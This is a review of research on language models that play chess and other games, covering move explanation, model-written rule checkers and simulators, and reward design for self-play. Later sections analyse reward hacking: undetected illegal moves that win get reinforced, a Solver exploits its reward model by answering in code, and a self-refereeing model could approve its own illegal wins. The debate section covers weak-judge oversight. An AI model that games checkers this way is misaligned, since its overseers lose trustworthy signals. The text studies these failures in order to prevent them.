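MAV can list moves but can't discuss them, because it learned no ordinary language. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026) combined a small language model with an existing chess network to build Queen, which plays chess and explains its moves. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine, and represents each square separately. Extra connections let the language model read the chess network's layer activations while it writes.

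The language model first had to learn to interpret these activations. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the new connections on questions whose answers a program had generated and checked. They then tested the model on questions left out of the training.

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pieces in the current position | 99.97% |
| Legal moves, captures, checks and attackers in the current position | 98.97% |
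| Pieces after one to eight further moves | 99.97% |
| Legal moves, captures, checks and attackers after one to eight further moves | 96.07% |

The researchers next trained the model on chess explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used Stockfish to remove explanations that recommended an illegal move or a clear mistake, which left 8,602 of the original 15,000 positions.

At this stage, the full system had a rating of 1782. Two other versions were each rated 514. One lacked the chess network but received the square of each piece as text and had the same kinds of training. The other had the chess network but wasn't trained on questions about the board. Another model that lost all 32 of its games was also rated 514, so this appears to be the lowest rating the test could give, and the true differences may be larger.

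The chess network clearly mattered, but the language model could make little use of it without learning to read its activations. The same problem could arise inside a single network, where a probe may find the board in the activations even if the part that writes an answer can't use all of that information.

After seven more rounds of training, Queen reached a rating of 2697, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. Bhaskar and colleagues did not repeat these seven rounds without the chess network, so only the ratings of 1782 and 514 show the network's effect directly.

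### Why legal play is different from detecting violations

MAV shows that a transformer can learn to track chess positions and apply the rules with very few errors, even on strange boards. When general-purpose models make illegal moves, the cause is therefore more likely to be their training, or how they use what they have learned, than a basic limit of the network. But a model's rate of illegal moves does not show what it would do if it had to check one of them.

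On random boards, MAV chooses legal moves 99.6% of the time, so it would choose about four illegal moves in 1,000 positions. Testing whether it can detect its own violations means checking whether it recognises those four moves as illegal. The 99.6% rate doesn't measure this, because it would be the same if MAV recognised all of them or none.

A program could use MAV's own list of legal moves to check the model's choice, rejecting any move that isn't on the list. On random boards, the list leaves out about 0.3% of legal moves, so this check would wrongly reject about three of the 996 legal choices if the omissions affected all moves equally. The check would catch an illegal choice only if the list left that move out.

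The published averages don't show how often this happens. The list and the choice come from the same network, so they may share errors, such as an overlooked pin. To measure detection, researchers would have to collect the model's illegal choices and count how many are missing from its lists.

Queen provides more direct evidence that a model can answer questions about legality accurately and still recommend illegal moves. Before it learned to write explanations, the model correctly answered 98.97% of questions about legal moves, captures, checks and attackers. Yet the first version that wrote explanations sometimes recommended illegal moves. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the limited strength of GPT-5.6 Sol and the small number of examples. The model's training did not include using such questions to check its own recommendations.

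The finished version of Queen could also produce false statements about the board. One published explanation described a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. In the later rounds of training, Bhaskar and colleagues relied on Stockfish to find illegal moves in Queen's explanations.

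## Having the model write the rule checker

A language model that makes mistakes when it checks moves in writing may still be able to write a program that checks them correctly. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *AutoHarness*. They started from a Kaggle chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

Game Arena gives a model three retries per move, so these losses probably came from positions where the model failed several times in a row. The figure is a share of losses and doesn't show how often the model made illegal moves. Preventing those moves wouldn't by itself have won the games, because the model would still have had to play them out.

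### The two functions

The model writes two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the board as text and returns a move, and `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns true or false.

During training, the two functions play without the language model. `propose_action` suggests a move, the other function checks whether it is legal, and the real game program then accepts or rejects it. If the game rejects a move that the checker accepted, the model revises both functions. If the checker also rejected the move, the model revises only `propose_action`, because the checker was right.

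Lou and colleagues give no rule for handling false alarms, where the checker rejects a legal move. AutoHarness researcher Carter Wendelken said in a talk that the feedback also covered whether the checker was right about a move (transcript in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents*, 2026). False alarms may therefore have counted against a program, but the published results don't show how often the finished checkers reject legal moves.

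Lou and colleagues print part of the chess program, including a function that tests whether a square is attacked. It checks for enemy pawns, knights and kings at the right distances, then follows each rank, file and diagonal until it meets a piece. In the first example position, a rook pins the knight on e2. Once the knight has moved, the function follows the e-file from the king to the rook and reports an attack. It would find any other pinned piece in the same way, however unusual the board.

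### Searching for a better program

The first version of a program often contains errors, so AutoHarness searches through many versions. Each round has four steps:

1. The program plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the program makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. A component called the critic collects up to five of the failed steps and combines their error messages.
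3. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the code, the failures and a description of the game, and writes a new version.
4. The new version joins a tree of all the versions so far, with its share of legal moves as its score.

AutoHarness then uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to revise next. It draws a random number for each version and picks the version with the highest number. Versions with good scores tend to get higher numbers, and so do versions that the model has rarely revised. The search may therefore choose a program that scored 70% and has been revised only once over one that scored 90% but hasn't improved after twenty revisions. Always revising the highest-scoring version could waste many rounds on a flaw that the model can't fix.

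Training ends when every move is legal or time runs out. Training took an average of 14.5 rounds across the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to compare players, and fewer than ten rounds in 19 of them. Chess took 64 rounds, more than any other game in the set. Two chess variants, labelled "blind" and "long", took only 19 and 16, so luck in the search probably matters as well as the difficulty of the rules.

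### Results in text games

Lou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 145 games from TextArena, a collection of games played through text. Some games list the available moves, which a program could copy, so the researchers removed these lists. They then tested each program in ten new runs of 1,000 steps, and none made an illegal move.

In the main version of AutoHarness, the language model still chooses the moves during real games. If the checker rejects a move, the harness repeats the prompt with a warning that the move was illegal, and the model tries again. The harness sends a move to the game only after the checker accepts it.

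With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. Flash with the harness won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without it. In 16 one-player games, where rewards run from 0 to 1, Flash averaged 0.745 with the harness and 0.673 without it, while Pro averaged 0.707.

In the two-player games, Flash could try again whenever its checker caught an error, but Pro had no second chance. Wendelken told Snorkel AI's reading group that the researchers had turned off the games' own retries so that failures would end a game quickly. The results therefore don't show that Flash became a better strategist than Pro, and Flash's lead would probably be smaller under Game Arena's rules, which allow retries.

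In actual play, the harness also let through some of Flash's illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games, although every program had a perfect record in the test runs. The next table gives the share of legal moves in these seven games. The last column is for a separate version of AutoHarness in which a program plays without the language model.

| Game | Flash alone | Flash with harness | Program alone |
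|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.70% | 96.59% | 100% |
| Rush Hour | 82.17% | 97.24% | 100% |
| Peg Jump | 67.97% | 98.25% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 91.89% | 98.48% | 100% |
| Lights Out | 100% | 99.76% | 100% |
| Bandit | 99.76% | 99.77% | 100% |
| 2048 | 96.57% | 99.86% | 100% |

Lou and colleagues don't explain the remaining illegal moves. One likely reason is that the moves in the test runs came from `propose_action`. If that function proposes only simple legal moves, even a checker that accepts everything would have a perfect record. The language model tries a wider range of moves, including illegal ones that may not have come up in the test runs. The perfect scores are therefore better evidence that the program's own moves are legal than that it can catch the language model's illegal moves.

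### Playing without the language model

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose good moves on their own. A program scores 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the reward at the end of the game. A program that always plays legally but gets no reward scores 0.5, so the search can improve a program's play only after the program follows the rules.

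These programs took 89.4 rounds on average and earned an average reward of 0.870 in the 16 one-player games. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, earned 0.844 with high reasoning effort and 0.635 with no extended reasoning. But GPT-5.2 with high effort scored higher than the programs in five games, the same in eight, and lower in three. The programs' higher average comes from large leads in those three games. In Peg Jump, for example, they scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429.

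The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues didn't try this version on two-player games. In those games, a program usually has to look ahead at the opponent's replies, which requires a simulator of the game as well as a way to choose moves.

### The referee behind the checker

During training in AutoHarness, the real game reported every illegal move, and the model used these reports to correct its program. The finished checker reproduces the game's own legality check, which the model worked out from these reports and its knowledge of the rules. AutoHarness therefore doesn't show that a model can find its own violations without help.

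Training stops as soon as a program makes only legal moves, so the number of rounds measures how much correction the model needed. Many simple games took one or two rounds. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed errors in its early programs and needed dozens of rounds of feedback to remove them. Stronger models would probably need fewer.

For ordinary chess, the learned checker has little practical value, because anyone who can train it already has a rules engine and could use that during play. A learned checker is more useful when the referee is available only during training, or when querying it is slow or expensive. Wendelken also told Snorkel AI's audience that games suit the method because researchers have, or can build, an exact environment to learn from, and that experiments are much harder without one.

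### Rules that the test games miss

A checker can pass every test game and still contain an error in a rule that none of those games involved. If an error shows up in a fraction *r* of games, the chance that it shows up in none of *N* independent games is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For example, an en passant error that shows up in 1% of games would go undetected about 61% of the time with 50 test games, and less than 1% of the time with 500.

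Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much harm such an error can do. The experiment used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, won by capturing the opposing general. If both generals were still alive after 100 half-moves, the player with more pieces won. This second rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent ones.

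Aguilar Martín then played two copies of the same search program against each other, one with the true rules and one without the extra rule. The second copy's simulator was right in at least 98% of the positions that came up in its search, but that copy scored only 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. A copy with the true rules scored 49.5% in its place. A competent player steers towards the positions where the rule matters, so the error lowers the score far more than its frequency in random games suggests.

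The same thing happened with simulators that a language model wrote. GPT-5.4 mini tried 20 times to write a simulator from a description that left out the extra rule, and each attempt was tested on about 40 random games. Nine passed, and the rule decided none of their test games. The nine scored 34.5% against the true rules. When the description included the rule, all 20 attempts passed and scored 47.1%.

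Showing the model more examples of the missing rule did not fix the problem. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translated the rules they received into code but didn't infer the missing one. A model has already learned the en passant rule in training, so it is more likely to include that rule in a chess program. It can still write the rule incorrectly, and random games may not reveal the mistake.

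AutoHarness may face another problem in chess because its checker receives only the text of the board. The sample text shows the pieces and the player's colour, but no castling or en passant rights. Suppose White has a pawn on e5 and Black has one on d5. White may capture en passant if the black pawn has just come from d7, but not if it came from d6. The text is the same in both cases, so the checker has to give the same answer and will be wrong in one of them. More training can't solve this unless later positions come with extra information, such as the previous move.

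The perfect test score in chess doesn't rule out errors in the checker. A program that never proposes castling or en passant will never break those rules, so its checker could have them wrong without affecting the score.

Better-chosen tests can find rare errors much faster than additional random games. Aguilar Martín built a small hidden-information game called Beacon and a faulty program that passed 2,000 random games but lost every game against a sound opponent. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. Someone testing a chess checker could similarly write positions with pins, castling and en passant captures, and compare the checker's output with a rules engine's.

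Only an exhaustive test can remove doubt about whether a model-written rule checker is correct. Aguilar Martín compared a model-written program for tic-tac-toe with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Chess has far too many positions to test this way.

### Writing the whole game

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the entire game as a program, which they call a code world model. Besides listing the legal moves, the program produces the position after each one, detects the end of the game and gives the score. A search program uses it to look ahead and choose moves, so the language model takes no part in playing the game.

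Gemini received the rules and five games played with random moves. The researchers turned every move in those games into automatic tests of the simulator, and Gemini revised its code until the code passed them all or Gemini had made 500 attempts. The researchers then tested the simulators on 10,000 new moves and played each one 200 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, without a list of legal moves. The table shows the five games without hidden information.

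| Game | Attempts needed | Correct on new moves | Gemini's forfeits in 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 100% | 0 |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% | 3 |
| Generalised chess | 5.2 | 100% | 189 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.93% | 200 |

Lehrach and colleagues invented generalised chess, the five-by-five game that Aguilar Martín later adapted, so Gemini could not have memorised its rules. Gemini wrote a simulator for the game that made no errors on the new moves, but the same model forfeited 189 of 200 games when it had to choose the moves itself.

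The backgammon simulators passed every test from the training games but were wrong on about seven in 10,000 new moves. Gin rummy, a card game with several stages of scoring, was much harder. After 500 attempts, its simulator still failed roughly a fifth of the tests. The player that relied on this simulator forfeited 94% of its games against a search program that had the true rules. Forfeits include crashes as well as illegal moves, but a player that relies on a faulty simulator cannot detect that the simulator's rules are wrong.

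A full simulator is worth the extra work if the rules are compact and good play depends on looking many moves ahead. It can also store castling and en passant rights between moves. A checker is better if the full game is hard to simulate, or if the language model's judgement is good enough once the checker has removed its illegal moves. Lou and colleagues argue that writing a complete simulator is too much work for complex games where a fairly simple strategy is enough.

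A chess rule checker does much of what a game simulator does. To test whether a move leaves the king safe, the checker has to make the move on a copy of the board, which is a large part of simulating the game.

### Why a program can succeed where written checks fail

A model that checks a move in writing has to read the board and apply the rules again in every position, and it can make an error each time. To write a program that does the checking, it mainly needs to state the rules precisely, which models do well. The program then reads the board and applies the rules. The harness runs the program on every move, so the model doesn't have to decide when to check.

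Errors in a program are also easier to correct. If a program doesn't test for pins, it will make the same mistake whenever a pinned piece moves. One report from the referee can lead the model to fix the function, and the fix then applies to every later position. A single correction helps much less when the model checks each move in writing, because it may miss one pin, catch the next, and miss the one after that.

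A separate program also shares fewer errors with the model that chooses the moves. If it reads the text correctly, it won't repeat the model's misreading of the board. But if the model has a rule wrong, it can write the same error into the program. For example, if the model treats castling through an attacked square as legal, it may propose that move, and a checker with the same error will accept it every time.

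## Self-play when something must detect violations

In self-play, a model learns from games against copies of itself. The results supply the reward, and the opponent improves along with the model, so researchers don't need human games or expert labels. But a result is only a useful reward if both players followed the rules. If a model wins with an illegal move and nothing detects it, training makes that move more likely.

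Self-play therefore needs a referee, which can be a program that offers only legal moves, a program that penalizes illegal ones, or another model.

### An illegal move that wins

Consider this position, with White to move:

`7k/7p/7P/8/3b4/8/5R2/6K1 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on g1, a rook on f2 and a pawn on h6. Black has a king on h8, a bishop on d4 and a pawn on h7. The bishop pins the rook, because the white king stands behind it on the same diagonal. The rook therefore has no legal moves, and White can only move the king, to f1, g2, h1 or h2.

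With best play, White draws. For example, after the king moves to g2, the bishop takes the rook, the king takes the bishop, and neither side can win with the remaining pawns.

Suppose White illegally moves the rook to f8, checking the black king. The king can't escape because the rook covers g8, the white pawn covers g7, and Black's own pawn occupies h7. Black also can't capture the rook or block the check. A referee that tests for checkmate but not for pins will declare White the winner.

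If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the best legal move earns 0 and the illegal one earns 1. Even if the model only occasionally overlooks the pin, without intending to cheat, training will reinforce the mistake. Black receives −1 although it broke no rules, so training also discourages its good moves, including the one that pinned the rook.

### The detection rate at which cheating stops paying

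Suppose the referee detects the illegal move with probability *d*. Let *W* be the reward for a win, *L* the expected reward after the best legal move, and *P* the penalty for a detected violation. The illegal move then has an expected reward of

(1 − *d*) × *W* − *d* × *P*

Cheating stops paying when this is less than *L*, which happens when

*d* > (*W* − *L*) / (*W* + *P*)

In the example, *W* is 1 and *L* is 0. If a detected violation loses the game, *P* is 1 and the referee has to catch more than half of all attempts. If the penalty is 10, catching more than one in eleven is enough.

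The next table gives the threshold for several penalties. The last column is for a position where every legal move loses, so *L* is −1.

| After a detected violation | Best legal move draws | Best legal move loses |
|---|---|---|
| The player tries again at no cost | 100% | 100% |
| The player loses the game | 50% | 100% |
| The game ends and the player gets −10 | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| The game ends and both players get 0 | 100% | Cheating pays even if always detected |

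A player who is already losing risks nothing by cheating if the only penalty is a loss. Letting players retry without penalty after they are caught creates a similar problem in every position, because a failed attempt to cheat has no consequence and a successful one wins. In both cases, cheating helps the player unless detection is certain.

The last row resembles a rule for a negotiation game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). The game program detects faulty messages and proposals and replies with instructions for correcting them. After five errors in a row, it ends the game and gives both players zero. In a game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the same rule would let a losing player get the equivalent of a draw by making five errors in a row.

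### Programs that offer only legal moves

The simplest solution is to make illegal moves impossible. Silver, Hubert and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 chess moves, most of which are illegal in any position. In a step called masking, a program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

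Suppose the network gives the illegal rook move in the example a probability of 60% and each of the four king moves 10%. Masking reduces the rook move's probability to zero and raises each king move's to 25%. AlphaZero therefore can't play the rook move or earn a reward for it, however badly the network misjudges the pin.

AlphaZero also uses the rules when it looks ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which replaces the rules with a learned model during the search. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current board position, so every move it plays is legal. Deeper in the search, it does not mask illegal moves and may explore them.

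MuZero quickly learns to give illegal moves low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. An illegal move inside the search can still distort MuZero's evaluation of a line, but it can't win a real game because the game program controls the moves and the result.

AlphaZero chooses a move after its program has removed the illegal ones, and MuZero learns to avoid moves that it never sees played, so neither system has to detect a violation. Their success at chess is therefore little evidence of whether a network could recognise a move as illegal.

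### Language models that play themselves

Masking is harder with a language model, which writes its reasoning and its move as text. Researchers usually let it answer freely and then use a program to check the answer.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with only three cards), and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides. The winner received 1, the loser −1, and both received 0 for a draw.

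SPIRAL gives a reward only at the end of a game and has no separate term for illegal moves, so any penalty for an illegal move depends on how the game program handles it. The games came from TextArena, a collection that Lou and colleagues later used for AutoHarness.

Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. These benchmarks test mathematics and general reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models became better at detecting violations. Liu and colleagues also monitored how often the models made invalid moves during training.

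SPIRAL keeps a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result, a step that turned out to be essential. It corrects for advantages like the first player's in tic-tac-toe, which make a win as first player less impressive than a win as second player. If the first player averages 0.4, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.

Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of 400 in training. A model that no longer writes out its reasoning also cannot check a move in writing before playing it.

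### A penalty of ten for invalid actions

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, made the cost of an invalid answer explicit. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players cooperate. The reward has three parts:

- **The game.** A win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 and a loss −2. The other games use chips won or cards played correctly.
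- **Validity.** Each valid action earns 0.05. An invalid one costs 10 and ends the game.
- **Length.** A term worth up to 0.5 per turn shrinks as the answer gets longer.

In tic-tac-toe, the threshold formula gives 2/12, or about 17%, for a drawn position and 4/12, or about 33%, for a lost one. A program that catches every invalid action is far above both thresholds, and any penalty greater than 2 would then remove the incentive to cheat. A larger penalty mainly affects how strongly the model learns from its early mistakes.

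MARSHAL subtracts the average return for the same role from each return. Suppose 5% of returns are −10 and the others average zero. The overall average is then −0.5, so a draw counts as 0.5, a loss as −1.5 and an invalid action as −9.5. Training pushes the model hardest to avoid invalid actions while they are common, and game results matter more once they become rare.

The penalty also lowers the scores of earlier moves, because MARSHAL scores each turn by adding up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game. If a model plays two valid moves and then an invalid one, the first move scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 10, or −9.9, before the length term. The two valid moves score almost as low as the invalid one, so only averaging over many games can distinguish them from it.

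*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng et al., 2024) divides the reward differently in a word game, giving more weight to actions near the end. In chess, this rule would assign most of the penalty to an illegal move that ends the game, but it would also give the most credit to an undetected illegal move that wins.

MARSHAL's prompt lists the legal actions on every turn. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by copying a listed action in the required format. The ChessArena results show that this is much easier than finding a legal move without help. Yuan and colleagues call this part of the reward a format reward. The reward is a sensible way to keep the games valid, but it doesn't require the model to work out why an action is illegal.

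### Results and ablations in MARSHAL

After training on all three games, the model improved on three related games it had not practised. The largest gain was 28.7 percentage points, in a poker game called Leduc Hold'em. Training also raised the model's average score on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, from 72.5% to 76.0% in a system where models argue with one another and from 79.1% to 82.2% in one where they cooperate.

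Yuan and colleagues then replaced self-play with games against a fixed opponent. The next table shows scores for the model trained only on tic-tac-toe, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives its scores as first and second player.

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 |
| Fixed opponent | 88.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 5.7 |

Training against the fixed opponent helped in tic-tac-toe but hurt in Connect Four. The tic-tac-toe test also favoured this method because it used the same opponent as training. Against a stronger version of that opponent, the model trained this way did worse than the self-play model when playing first.

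The model that trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent did far worse in other games. It lost all of its tic-tac-toe games and scored zero in both versions of Hanabi. Even a weak player usually draws a few games of tic-tac-toe, so the model may have been giving invalid answers, which lose immediately. The scores alone don't show whether it gave invalid answers or just played very badly.

With the usual length term, the model trained on tic-tac-toe lost 9.6% of its small Hanabi games because its answers were too long. Another ablation removed the term, and the share rose to 20.4%. A large penalty for invalid actions in one game evidently does not prevent every unusable answer in another.

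These ablations don't isolate the effect of the 10-point penalty. To measure it, researchers would have to train the same model with penalties of different sizes and count its illegal actions when it isn't given a list of legal ones. They could also ask it to judge whether its own actions are legal.

### What a reward for legal moves teaches

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, rewarded legal moves directly and then examined the models' internals. They used tic-tac-toe, which is small enough for a program to list every position along with its legal and best moves. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with one billion.

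In one version of the training, the model had to give any legal move, and in another the best move. It answered questions about single positions, so this was not self-play. But the reward was like that in a game with a perfect referee, because a program checked the move and the format of the answer.

Training improved accuracy by more than learning the format would explain. Untrained models that were forced to use the required format found the best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, while trained models found it in 27% to 76%.

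But the improvement depended on how the prompt described the board. The best model's accuracy was 73% when the board was described in words and fell to 44% when it was drawn in text characters. Replacing X and O with other symbols caused a smaller drop, and making both changes often brought the models close to their performance before training.

The models also handled equivalent boards inconsistently. Rotating a tic-tac-toe board by 90 degrees rotates the best move with it, but the models chose corresponding moves on such boards only 56.7% of the time, even when the training data had included those boards. They did so 57.7% of the time for boards left out of training in every orientation.

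Nagar and Tan conclude that training mostly taught the models to make better use of information stated in the prompt, such as whose turn it is and which squares are occupied. That is enough to determine legality in tic-tac-toe, where any empty square is legal until the game ends, but it would not be enough in chess, where a move to an empty square can expose the player's own king to check.

Their most relevant result concerns boards that can't occur in a real game, such as one with five X's and one O. Probes separated these from legal boards almost perfectly at every layer, yet the models still gave ordinary moves on them.

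The probes could have separated most of the boards by counting X's and O's, so their success doesn't necessarily mean that the models represented the boards as illegal. Of the 14,205 impossible boards, 13,637 (96%) have the wrong number of X's or O's. A probe that only compared the two counts would score about 0.98 on the researchers' scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reported score was 1.00, so the probes probably used other information too.

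Still, the network contained the information needed to reject many of the boards, but the models did not act on it. Training had rewarded them for giving moves and never for reporting a problem. A reward for legal moves can therefore improve play without teaching a model to report problems.

### Games that a model writes

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each train on only three games. Adding more by hand is slow, and each new game needs its own referee. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models write the games, including the code that decides which moves are legal.

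Each game uses one of three templates based on the games from SPIRAL. The template's fixed code assigns the rewards, describes the position to each player and keeps hidden information hidden. The model fills in a few functions that check whether an action is legal, compute the next position and determine who has won.

The fixed code ensures that one player's reward is always the opposite of the other's. But it relies on model-written functions to determine facts about the game, such as whether a move is legal. If the legality function accepts an illegal move and that move wins the game, the fixed code will work as designed and reward the player for winning.

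GameSmith therefore checks each game in several steps:

1. One model writes the rules in words, and another turns them into code. If a test fails, the second model gets the error and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
2. A program runs the game many times. It checks that every game ends, that the rewards add up to zero and that hidden information doesn't reach the wrong player. It also checks that a simple reference player can play the game.
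3. A model from a different family writes the game again from the same rules, without seeing the first version. The program plays both versions with the same random seeds and the same players. If the outcomes ever differ, it rejects the game.
4. The program also rejects games that duplicate earlier ones.

The procedure then makes variants with different symbols, rules or board sizes. Changing the symbols must leave every outcome the same, and changing a rule must alter at least one outcome. The final set has 26 new games and 336 variants.

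The independent second version is the most useful safeguard for legality. Generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong rule, but many earlier projects checked only that it ran. GG-Bench, an earlier collection of model-written games, compared code with descriptions by hand for only ten games.

Two versions can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the rules forbid "the centre square on the first move". This could mean the first move of the game or each player's first move. If both versions use the interpretation the designer didn't intend, their outcomes will still match. The comparison can also miss an error in a rule that rarely comes up in the test games, as happened with the simulators that Aguilar Martín tested.

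The training results are good, but they don't measure the quality of the referees. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%. The first stage reached 60.6% when the same amount of training text came from only the three SPIRAL games. So most of the improvement came from learning from a larger model, and about two points came from the additional games.

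### When a model is the referee

Some rules are hard to write as code. For example, a word game may forbid hints that give away the answer, and enforcing that rule takes judgement. Researchers may instead ask a language model to decide whether a player has broken such a rule.

Hongler and Emil (2025) allow for this in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*. Their games score players by how predictable a piece of text is to a language model. If the model gives the word "bishop" a probability of 1/8, the word has a surprisal of 3 bits. If a player's hint raises the probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, so the player has reduced it by 2 bits.

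An instruction called "ensure" has a model judge whether a condition holds. A game could use it to forbid hints that translate the target word. If the target word were "bishop", the hint "Läufer", the German name for the chess piece, would make it much more predictable. The score is an exact calculation, but the player would still keep the points if the judging model failed to recognise the translation.

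In *Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which responds to them. A separate reward model scores the responses, and the Challenger earns more when the Solver does badly. This basic version doesn't require the instructions or the responses to make sense.

Without a further reward for quality, the exchanges could turn into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver began to answer most requests in Python code, even when code was clearly unhelpful, because the reward model gave those answers high scores. As with the rook move to f8, the referee missed a fault and training made it more common.

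The researchers responded by adding a self-reward, in which the model rates the quality of each exchange and both players receive the rating on top of their other rewards. The Challenger then gains less from a confusing instruction, and the Solver gains less from an answer that only exploits the reward model. Training became more stable, but no exact test exists for the quality of a conversation, so it is hard to count the faults that the self-reward misses.

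### False alarms and blind spots

A model used as a referee will also reject some legal moves. If it does so with probability *f*, and the penalty is the same as for a real violation, a legal move has an expected reward of (1 − *f*) × *L* − *f* × *P*. Legal play is then better than cheating when

*P* × (*d* − *f*) > (1 − *d*) × *W* − (1 − *f*) × *L*

The checker from the earlier example catches 80% of illegal moves and wrongly rejects 10% of legal ones. With this checker, any penalty above about 0.29 makes the legal move better in the drawn position with the pinned rook. In a lost position, the penalty has to be above about 1.57, so counting a rejected move as a lost game isn't enough to make the legal move better.

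If *d* is no greater than *f*, no penalty deters illegal moves, because it falls on legal moves at least as often as on illegal ones. GPT-4 met this condition when Stechly and colleagues had it check graph colourings. In self-play with that referee, a larger penalty would only have made honest play less attractive.

Even a good checker may raise too many false alarms for a rule like MARSHAL's, which ends the game after one violation. If each legal move had a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, a player would get through 40 legal moves only about 1.5% of the time.

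The average detection rate can also be misleading, because training changes which illegal moves the model makes. Suppose a referee catches 95 of 100 illegal moves and misses five, all involving pieces pinned on a diagonal. Training discourages the 95 and rewards the five. Most of the remaining violations may then be ones the referee misses, so its detection rate falls even though the referee hasn't changed. For the rook move to f8, *d* was zero from the start, so no penalty could have prevented it.

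A model that referees its own games is especially likely to miss illegal moves, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks them. Training that also updates the referee could reward the model for approving its own illegal wins. Researchers can reduce these risks by keeping the referee fixed, choosing it from another model family, and regularly checking a sample of its verdicts against a rules engine.

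The opponent could also help detect illegal moves. In the example, Black loses if the rook move stands, so Black has a strong reason to point out that the bishop on d4 now attacks the king on g1. A referee that missed the pin could confirm this by looking at a single diagonal. But Black would have the same reason to object to a legal checkmate, so the referee still has to check whether the objection is true.

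## How a debate over legality works and how it can collapse

An opponent who wants to win has a reason to point out illegal moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge was meant to be human, though most later experiments use a smaller model.

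In a debate over legality, one model proposes a move and claims that it is legal, and a second model, the critic, attacks the claim. The debate is zero-sum. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### One disputed square

Here is a constructed debate about the position with the pinned knight on e2. The judge knows how the pieces move but can look at only one square of the position after the move.

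1. The proposer claims that the knight's move from e2 to f4 is legal.
2. The critic objects that the black rook on e8 now attacks the white king on e1.
3. The proposer has to name a square where the objection gets the board wrong.
4. The judge looks at that square and decides.

The objection depends on the rook being on e8, the king being on e1, and the six squares between them being empty. All eight claims are true, so the proposer loses whichever one it disputes. If it claims that a black pawn on e5 blocks the rook, the judge looks at e5 and finds it empty.

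The same procedure protects legal moves from false objections. Suppose the proposer moves the king to d2, and the critic claims that a black queen on a5 attacks it. The proposer replies that a5 is empty, and the judge checks that square and accepts the move. Without the debate, the judge would have to check all fourteen places from which an attack on d2 could come. Checking only a5 is enough as long as the critic would have named a real attacker if there were one.

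Irving and colleagues explain the benefit with an analogy from complexity theory. If one debater supplies a witness *x*, the judge can apply its own check, *H*, to confirm claims of the form "there is an *x* that passes *H*". Adding a second debater, who replies with *y*, extends this to claims of the form "there is an *x* that passes *H* whatever the reply *y*". The objection to the knight's move has this second form because it holds whichever of its eight squares is challenged.

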